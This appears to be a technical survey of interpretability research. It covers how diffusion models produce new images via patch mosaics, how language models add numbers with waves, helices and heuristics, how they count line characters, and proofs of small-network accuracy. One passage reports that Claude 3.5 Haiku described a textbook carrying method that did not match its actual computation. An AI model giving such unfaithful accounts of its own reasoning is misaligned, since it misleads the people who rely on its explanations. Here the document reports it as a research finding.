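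Some symmetries are easier to learn than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes, given as sets of points, using a limited number of transformed copies of each. It learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few copies. Combinations of these were harder to learn on a dataset of everyday objects, and transformations that distort angles were the hardest. When trained only on small transformations, the network still became largely invariant to larger ones.

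They also found a mechanism for rotations. Attention scores each pair of points x and y in proportion to x·By, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is a multiple of the inner product x·y, which doesn't change when both points rotate together. B need not have exactly this form, because attention depends only on the differences between one point's scores. In a network trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention patterns for new objects stayed nearly constant as the objects turned. This learned symmetry is approximate, whereas a built-in symmetry provably holds for every input, apart from the errors that the pixel grid introduces in images.

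## Image generators whose output a formula predicts

Diffusion models are a widely used type of image generator. For some small convolutional diffusion models, a formula predicts each pixel of the generated image from the training images and the random noise that the model starts with.

To train a diffusion model, a computer adds random noise to training images and adjusts a network, the denoiser, to estimate the originals. The noise level σ ranges from barely visible to strong enough to hide almost all of the image. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the original.

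To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise. The first estimate is only a blur, so the computer moves the noisy image y a small part of the way towards the estimate D(y), lowers σ slightly and runs the denoiser again. With infinitely small steps, y follows

dy/dσ = (y − D(y)) / σ

as σ falls to 0. This version of the procedure uses no randomness after the start, so the same noise always leads to the same image. Researchers can therefore compare a formula with a trained network one image at a time.

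### The perfect denoiser can only copy

A noisy image could have come from any of the training images x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, though some are more likely than others. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, with each image weighted by the probability that y came from it:

D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights add up to 1, and wᵢ is proportional to e^(−|y − xᵢ|²/2σ²), where |y − xᵢ|² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of y and xᵢ.

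Suppose that images have two pixels and the training set is (1, 1) and (−1, −1), one white image and one black. The formula then gives both pixels the same value:

D(y) = (m, m), with m = tanh((y₁ + y₂)/σ²)

Since the two estimates are equal, they cancel in the equation for the difference between the pixels, which leaves d(y₁ − y₂)/dσ = (y₁ − y₂)/σ. The difference therefore shrinks in proportion to the noise level σ and reaches zero when σ does. The average of the two pixels moves to 1 if y₁ + y₂ was positive at the start and to −1 if it was negative, so the only possible results are the two training images.

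The same happens with any finite training set. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop. The closer y is to one training image, the more weight that image gets, and the more strongly it pulls y towards itself. A diffusion model that produces new images therefore cannot have reached the minimum of its loss.

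In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues observed trained networks both copying training images and producing new ones. They trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then gave both networks the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own set. With 1,000, the results resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either training set, so both had missed the optimum in almost the same way.

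### Restoring each pixel from a patch

Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance under shifts. Each pixel's estimate depends only on a patch around it, and the rule is the same everywhere. They worked out which denoiser has the lowest loss among all those with both properties, and the answer is again a weighted average:

estimate for a pixel = sum of w(p) × (central pixel of p), over all training patches p

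The weight w(p) is proportional to e^(−|q − p|²/2σ²), where q is the noisy patch around the pixel. The sum includes patches from every position in every training image. Each pixel has its own set of weights, so different parts of the picture can move towards different training images.

With patches of a single pixel, the two-pixel example becomes

D(y) = (tanh(y₁/σ²), tanh(y₂/σ²))

With the patch denoiser, each pixel moves to 1 or −1 according to its own sign. For example, at σ = 1 and y = (0.8, −0.2), the perfect denoiser returns (0.54, 0.54) and the patch denoiser returns (0.66, −0.20). The perfect denoiser then ends at (1, 1), and the patch denoiser ends at (1, −1), which is not in the training set. The patch denoiser can produce four images, including two that are not in the training set.

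A training set containing only the image (1, −1) shows how locality and equivariance differ in their effects. With locality alone, each pixel uses only patches from its own position, and the result is always (1, −1). Adding equivariance lets the patches come from any position, which makes all four images possible. Equivariance without locality gives only two images, the training image and its shifted copy (−1, 1).

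Larger patches overlap, so neighbouring pixels must partly agree. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, every pixel ends with exactly the value at the centre of the training patch most similar to the patch around it. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic. If the training set is one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3×3, the mosaic can be any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

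The one-pixel formula is also the perfect denoiser for a training set of all four images. This equivalence isn't guaranteed when patches overlap. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that, without further argument, we can't assume combined patch estimates correspond exactly to any probability distribution over whole images.

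### How closely the formula matches trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on two convolutional architectures. Their ResNet had eight layers, and each pixel of its estimate depended on at most a 17×17 patch of a 32×32 image. In their UNet, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, each pixel could in principle depend on the whole image.

The formula needs a patch size for each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli had no way to predict it, so they chose the sizes that made the formula's output best match the trained network's estimates. The patches began large and shrank to 3×3 pixels by the last few steps. The fitting is modest, since it sets one number per step while the formula predicts thousands of pixel values per image, but it requires a trained network.

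For each network, they generated 100 images twice, once with the network and once with the formula, from the same starting noise. The table gives the median r² between the two versions, where 1 is a perfect match. It also gives the score of the perfect denoiser, which copies training images, for comparison.

| Training images | ResNet: patch formula | ResNet: perfect denoiser | UNet: patch formula | UNet: perfect denoiser |
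|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The networks took 150 steps to generate these images, and the formula took 20. When the networks also took 20, most of them matched the formula less closely, and the match fell to 0.82 for the UNet on CIFAR-10. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

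The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes. Some networks trained on images of clothes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula generated the same trousers from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form on one side of the image regardless of how many are on the other.

The exact symmetry varied between networks. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which provide information about a pixel's distance from the edge, so the formula compares edge patches only with other edge patches. When Kamb and Ganguli instead trained a ResNet on images of digits that wrapped around at the edges, the formula scored 0.77, while a version limited to patches from the same position scored 0.36. For the UNet trained on faces, the version limited to the same position scored higher, at 0.90. Eyes and mouths are in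 similar places in all the CelebA photographs, and the UNet can use the whole image to determine a pixel's position.

### Where attention breaks the match

Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which are not local. For a UNet with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the perfect denoiser's 0.48. In the largest group of images, the network seemed to turn the formula's mosaic into a coherent object, often by smoothing the background and sharpening the object.

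*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) examines what attention adds in diffusion transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. For a given position and noise level, the patch formulas use the same surroundings in every image, whereas attention can select different surroundings for each image. Kang and colleagues gave a trained transformer only some patches of a noisy image and measured how much worse its estimate became. At low noise, the patches that attention selected for that image were the most useful. At high noise, the nearest patches worked as well or better, especially on the varied photographs of ImageNet.

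Attention's departures from the fixed patches are therefore most useful towards the end of generation, when details form. The selections made by a transformer with 131 million parameters also worked for one with 459 million, which suggests that they depend more on the images than on the particular network.

### Is the cause in the network or in the data?

Kadkhodaie and colleagues had proposed a different explanation before the patch formula appeared. Near any noisy image, their denoising networks act like a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns in the image, and its eigenvalues determine how much of each pattern the network keeps. For faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours and filled the smooth regions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis because the waves change to fit the shapes in each image.

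To find out whether the waves came from the data, they trained a network on images that each showed one disk. The images varied in only five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, a perfect denoiser would keep five patterns and remove the rest. The network kept those five but also kept waves along the disk's edge and across the background, so it left in some noise that it could have removed. They also rearranged the pixels of every face image in the same way. This loses no information, but networks trained on the scrambled faces performed much worse.

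These experiments show that the architecture favours certain solutions even when better ones exist. But the experiments don't yield a formula for individual images, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues don't formally define the class of waves.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the images rather than from convolution. Their evidence is that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolution built in, is local in much the same way as a trained network. This denoiser is known as the Wiener filter, and it depends only on the average training image and the covariance of the pixels. For the training set of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it gives

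D(y) = (m, m), with m = (y₁ + y₂)/(2 + σ²)

Both pixels count equally because they always match in the training set. If the training set contained all four images, the pixels would be uncorrelated, and the filter would estimate each from its own value alone, as y₁/(1 + σ²) and y₂/(1 + σ²). In photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated, so the filter relies mainly on a pixel's neighbourhood. More specialised data sets can have very different patterns of correlation.

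The two explanations make different predictions for the original two-pixel training set. If correlations in the data determine the patch, it covers both pixels, so the patch denoiser can only copy training images. New images appear only if something in the architecture limits each estimate to a single pixel.

Levine and Weiss argue in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) that neither the data nor locality alone is enough to explain what a model generates. They prove that a linear denoiser generates images from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training set. In the two-pixel example, a linear denoiser produces two equal pixels of any shade. The same two training images can therefore lead to two, four or infinitely many results, depending on the denoiser.

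They also trained several versions of a UNet on the same 1,000 faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, produced new and fairly realistic faces. Shrinking it four times mostly produced copies of training images, and shrinking it twice produced severely distorted images. A version with fewer channels produced blurred faces, although its patches were the same size as the standard version's. Locality isn't necessary for novelty either. A network without convolution, in which every pixel could affect every other, copied its training images when its hidden layer had 1,000 neurons but not when it had 500 or 100.

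Other researchers have found that the architecture has little effect on the images. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared seven diffusion models, including one based on a transformer, and found that different architectures turn the same noise into closely similar images. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, measured an r² of 0.93 between two networks on CIFAR-10. They note that the agreement extends to networks with attention, which are not equivariant under shifts. Convolution therefore can't fully explain the agreement.

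The amount of data may explain the conflict with Levine and Weiss. Their 1,000 faces are in the range where Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw networks change from copying to producing new images, and small differences in architecture could determine which of the two a network does. With far more images, different networks may all be close to the same solution.

### Generating images without training

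The patch formula can generate images without gradient descent, but it takes a lot of computation because every step compares the patch around each pixel with all the patches in the training set. The formula that Lukoianov and colleagues derived from pixel correlations doesn't need patch sizes from a trained network. It compares each patch only with training patches at the same position, but it still uses every training image.

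Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion*, reduced the computation by using only part of the training set. At high noise, many images have similar weights, so a random sample gives nearly the same average as the full set. At low noise, only the closest images matter, and a quick comparison of shrunken copies is enough to find candidates. The table shows the time per step in seconds.

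| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ (faces) | AFHQ (animal faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli | 5.98 | 37.16 | 15.09 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 2.80 | 6.04 | 24.90 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula on part of the training set | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With this shortcut, Shang and colleagues ran such a formula on ImageNet for the first time, at 64×64 pixels. A run of 100 steps takes a little over four minutes, compared with about three hours using the full training set. The r² between the formula's output and a trained network's was 0.51, or 0.58 when the formula used only images of the requested class.

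Without the shortcut, it was hard to weight the training images well. Lukoianov and colleagues' method deliberately evens out the weights, which blurs the image. When Shang and colleagues removed this step, the formula produced collages of training patches. Some pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, included pieces of human hands. Using only part of the training set reduced both the blurring and the collage effect.

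Niedoba and colleagues reimplemented the main formulas and compared them with the same trained network on CIFAR-10:

| Method | r² |
|---|---|
| Perfect denoiser | −0.14 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.66 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 |
| Patch formula tuned to imitate a trained network | 0.76 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 |

These values may not be comparable with Kamb and Ganguli's, because they can be negative and the networks differ. Even so, they suggest that the close match in the original experiments doesn't hold for stronger networks. The Wiener filter's score is surprisingly high for a method that uses only averages and correlations, but its images are oversaturated, and the Lukoianov formula has a lower squared error. The best formula in the table requires training, because Niedoba and colleagues fitted its weights to one network's estimates and added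 images generated by that network to the training set.

The patch formulas reproduce the broad layout of the networks' images, but the images they produce have fine-grained artefacts and often don't form a coherent whole. The formulas also take more computation than the networks and need the training images at every step, while a trained network needs only its weights. They are therefore a poor substitute for training in general image generation, but are more practical when there is very little data to search. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a closed-form denoiser to generate images from a single example.

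## How language models add numbers

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. The last digit of a sum wraps around like a clock, although the sum itself doesn't. Raising either number by 10 leaves that digit unchanged, so finding it is addition modulo 10. A language model could therefore find the last digit with the waves that small networks use for modular addition, but it would need another method to find the size of the answer.

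A language model reads text in chunks called tokens. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, reads every number up to 361 as one token. It doesn't receive the digits separately, so it has to learn from text that 36 ends in a 6.

### Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues started with GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on text. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. They then examined how much each layer contributed to the score of each candidate answer.

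The contributions were mostly waves across the candidates. Some were slow, and the strongest fast ones had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 favours all the even numbers or all the odd ones. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves were enough to pick out 108. Slow waves alone would be imprecise because they are nearly flat near their peaks. One number away from its peak, a wave of period 520 is still at 99.99% of its maximum, while a wave of period 10 has dropped to 81%.

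To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow or the fast ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the hidden layers of neurons, or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Hidden layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

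The errors fit these separate roles. Without slow waves in the hidden layers, answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. The errors were smaller than 6 when attention lacked fast waves instead.

The fast waves came from the earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights, it didn't develop any. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller version, reached only 54% accuracy from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it started with number embeddings from a model trained on text.

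*Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that training on addition alone can also produce circles, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If a number takes up several tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, so the model has to solve a modular problem. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the result varies with the training method.

### Numbers on a helix

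In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models without training them further. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark described the internal signal for a number *a* with nine coordinates. One is *a* itself, and the others are a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring, and they also call the version with four circles a helix. On the period-10 circle, 27 is seven tenths of the way round, in the same place as 7 and 17. These three numbers have different positions on the period-100 circle and on the line.

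To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the signal at that number with the signal for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Substituting only the helix's nine-coordinate approximation of the right signal raised the score by 7.21, or 86% as much. An approximation using the nine directions that capture the most variation in the signal raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial approximation raised it by 3.09.

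Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use the Clock method known from small transformers, which rotates the point for a by the angle for b. In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Hidden layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and hidden layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, but they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities. They found weaker evidence for a helix of the sum in Llama and think it may use additional methods.

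Adding numbers by their positions on a straight line requires great precision, even though a line seems simpler than a helix. A line fitted GPT-J's number signals almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

The waves also explain many of GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 74% were off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the pattern that failing to carry would produce, in which answers are 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to more than 10. They attribute the errors to a strong wave of period 10 in the final scores, which also raises the scores of the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. Zhou and colleagues found that all the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on their addition questions were multiples of 10, although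 they couldn't examine those models' internal computations.

### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They concluded instead that these models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a single algorithm for arithmetic.

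One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this slightly favours the correct answer, 158, over numbers outside the range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron determines the answer, but enough of them raise the score of 158 to make it the highest.

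Llama 3 8B could produce correct answers with about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the problems that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule covered, so a neuron could match a rule without following it exactly.

Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that type covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. Removing neurons chosen for each problem lowered accuracy more. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage of training that Nikankin and colleagues examined. The rules formed gradually, without the sudden change seen in grokking.

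The account explains mistakes less well. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. They broke the model's internal signals into features and followed how these affected one another. They found two paths running in parallel:

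- One path estimates the size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by up to 4 in either direction without changing the answer, but a larger error would make the answer wrong by a multiple of 10.

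When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. This was not how it had calculated the answer, because the same features produced the 95 in this conversation as when Claude was given only the sum. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

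The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Counting characters on a curve

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of a fixed width, it also has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains, so that it can start a new line in the right place. But tokens don't come labelled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the width is 50 characters and the line already contains 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

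Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents counts from 1 to 150 as points on a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Several attention heads in the first two layers build the curve together by adding up estimates based on the number and length of the tokens.

Other heads compare the count with the line width, which the model represents along a similar curve. Each head rotates one curve so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, and it responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Together, several heads with different offsets give the number of characters left. The model represents this number and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Such a boundary ranked a real line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

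The curve is useful for the same reason as the helix. If the 150 values lay on a straight line, neighbours would be hard to distinguish unless the line were very long. Rotating the curve also adds an offset to every count at once, which multiplying the values on a straight line cannot do.

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the signal in the six dimensions with the average signal for another count, the model started a new line at a different point. They also used their account to construct an illusion with the characters "@@", which can mark a new place to start counting in listings of changes to computer code. When they inserted these characters into ordinary prose, some of the counting heads attended to them as well as to the previous line break, and the model's prediction of a new line was disrupted. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

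Gurnee and colleagues do not explain how the model estimates the width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extended the study to openly available models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

Ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, can describe the same counts. Both descriptions are accurate, but the curve makes it much easier to see how the heads compare counts with widths. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with many separate features a "complexity tax".

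### Waves and rules in the same neurons

The waves and the heuristics are also partly two descriptions of the same thing. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the disagreement cannot come only from a difference between models. Any rule about a number's last digit is a sum of waves. For example, let m = n − 5, and consider

1 + 2cos(2πm/10) + 2cos(4πm/10) + 2cos(6πm/10) + 2cos(8πm/10) + cos(πm)

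This equals 10 if the whole number n ends in 5, and 0 otherwise. The periods are 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, including the four that Zhou and colleagues found. Even the waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 alone add up to 5 for the right digit and at most 1.24 for any other. A rule about size, such as "between 150 and 180", relies mostly on waves with longer periods.

This doesn't settle whether the neurons work together as the Clock method requires. Nikankin and colleagues think the waves are only part of a more complex mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence by showing how individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B produce the waves.

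Feucht and colleagues asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months as a circle and could find the answer by turning that circle. When the researchers copied part of the internal signal from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model usually gave the total before wrapping around, such as 14, or sometimes that total plus 100. The copied signal often contained the right sum even when the model had named the wrong month. For these questions, the model therefore uses the circle of months to store the input and the answer, but not to calculate.

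The addition takes place mainly in layer 18, where 28 neurons compute most of it. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group's outputs add up like arrows that point to the answer's position on a circle. For 18 + 4, the period-10 group points to 2 and the period-2 group points to "even".

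Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so one sum can carry the wave for the first number and the other the wave for the second. The trigonometric identities require this kind of multiplication, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. About 17 of the 28 neurons work this way in calculations with months, weekdays and hours, but in ordinary addition all 28 mix both numbers in both sums.

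One of the period-2 neurons is active when Llama adds an even number and an odd number. Nikankin and colleagues could classify it as a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as a wave. Llama's addition therefore looks like a bag of rules when researchers examine the neurons one at a time, and like a Clock when they examine each group as a whole. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently, and they did not study how Llama converts 14 to February.

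### Carrying in a model that writes one digit at a time

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a newer model, Qwen3-4B, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to predict the carry from columns it has not yet written.

Wen and colleagues call this amount the carry potential. If the columns to the right of the current digit add up to r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, it is

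r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The carry into a digit is its carry potential rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so the first digit of the sum is 6.

In the model's last layer, the internal signals vary smoothly with the carry potential. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with random noise, then rounds it down to get the carry. Errors should then occur mostly when the potential is close to a whole number, and the digit should be wrong by one. For example, if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the model would wrongly carry 1 about 16% of the time at a potential of 0.95, and almost never at 0.5. The measured errors followed this pattern.

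Simple classifiers could often recover the correct digit from the internal signal even when the model wrote the wrong one. Wen and colleagues corrected errors by checking the decoded column sum and carry potential against the digit the model was about to write.

Qwen's errors therefore come from carrying, unlike GPT-J's. Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected that models that read numbers digit by digit would need additional methods.

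### How much remains unexplained

In the studies, researchers measured how much of a model's performance remained when they kept only the parts they had identified, or replaced those parts with a formula.

| Model | What the researchers kept or substituted | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | The components important for arithmetic | 96% of the right answer's relative score |
| GPT-J | The helix, in place of a number's full signal | 86% of the effect on the right answer's score |
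| GPT-J | Wave formulas, in place of the inputs to the top 1% of neurons | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of the neurons in layer 18 | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |

These percentages are not comparable. The 96% shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right components, but not that they know how each one works. The 86% for Llama 3.1 applies to only one layer, with the rest of the model left intact.

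The wave formulas for GPT-J are the most demanding test because they replace the neurons' inputs with an explicit description. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the top 1% of neurons, with their real inputs, and replaced the others with their averages, the model solved 80% of the test problems. With the formulas in place of the real inputs, it solved three quarters as many, or about 60%, so the formulas fail to account for roughly 40% of the problems. The formulas also cannot replace training, because the researchers fitted them to a trained model.

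The share may be different in larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, and Kimi K3 has about 700 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, the newest model in these studies.

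## Small networks as tests of whether an explanation is complete

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by replacing the parts it leaves out with average values and measuring how well the network still performs. An explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete, because the omitted parts may matter on untested inputs. Researchers have developed stricter tests for small networks. One requires the explanation to yield a proof about the network's accuracy, and another requires it to predict that accuracy from the weights.

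### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to write a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. For anything the explanation leaves out, the program uses the worst possible values instead of the average ones. The researchers judge the result by the length of the proof, measured by how much arithmetic the program does, and by how close the guaranteed minimum is to the true accuracy.

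Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. A proof that involves no computation can guarantee only that the accuracy is at least 0%. A complete explanation should make it possible to write a short proof that guarantees a minimum accuracy close to the true one.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The transformers had one attention step and no hidden layer of neurons, and they reached an average accuracy of 99.92%. Attention gives each number a weight, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input contains 50 and 48, for example, 50 gets about 12 times as much weight as 48. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

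The structure of attention greatly reduces the number of inputs to check. A wrong answer scores higher than the right one only if a certain sum, with one term for each input number, is positive. Take the input 50, 12, 7, 20. If the term for 12 is larger than the term for 7, replacing the 7 with another 12 increases the sum. If it is smaller, replacing the 12 with another 7 does. So if the network is right on both 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 7, 7, 20, it must also be right on 50, 12, 7, 20. (The order of the numbers has a small effect, for which the proof assumes the worst case.) The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

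An even shorter proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers by assuming the worst case for each number well below the largest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about all sufficiently small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

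Across 102 ways of constructing the proof, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. But understanding the network better could improve a guarantee with almost no increase in proof length. In the shortest proof in the table, the worst cases for several parts of the network are calculated separately, although they can't all occur on the same input. Some parts hardly vary with one of the numbers, so Gross and colleagues replaced them with their averages and assumed the worst only about the small deviations. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

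For proofs of the same length, the guarantees also tended to be better in networks that more closely fitted the explanation, which treats attention as depending only on the size of each number. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method can grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. The guaranteed accuracies for networks that multiply permutations are an example.

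### Small errors that add up in a proof

The attention pattern in these networks comes from multiplying four matrices. One mode of the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only that mode causes little error. A shorter proof would simplify each of the four matrices before multiplying them. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the simplifications still caused little error in practice, but the upper limit they could prove for the error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless.

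A proof can't rely on errors cancelling unless something explains why they cancel. Suppose a score contains 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network almost never makes a mistake, but the proof can't show that.

Gross and colleagues call this structureless noise. They suspect that why such errors don't build up from layer to layer often has no short explanation. If so, a short, tight proof may be impossible even when researchers have found all the structure. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

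### A hidden layer that approximates an integral

The transformers that found the largest number had no hidden layer of neurons, usually the hardest part of a network to compress into a short description. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the hidden layer of a network that adds modulo 59 by the Pizza method. This layer has to double the halfway angle between the two inputs. Earlier researchers had run the layer on every input and confirmed that it does this, but that check doesn't explain how.

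Each of the 512 neurons has one main frequency, and its output phase is twice its input phase φ. With θ = 2πk/59 for frequency k, a neuron's contribution to the score of a candidate answer z is proportional to

ReLU(cos(θ(x + y)/2 + φ)) · cos(θz + 2φ)

This leaves out the factor that weakens Pizza scores when x and y are far apart on the circle. If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, their sum would become an integral:

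∫ ReLU(cos(θ(x + y)/2 + φ)) · cos(θz + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ(x + y − z))

where φ runs from −π to π. The result is the wave that peaks at the right answer. The real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under this curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, the size of its weights sets the width, and the height is the value of the curve at that phase.

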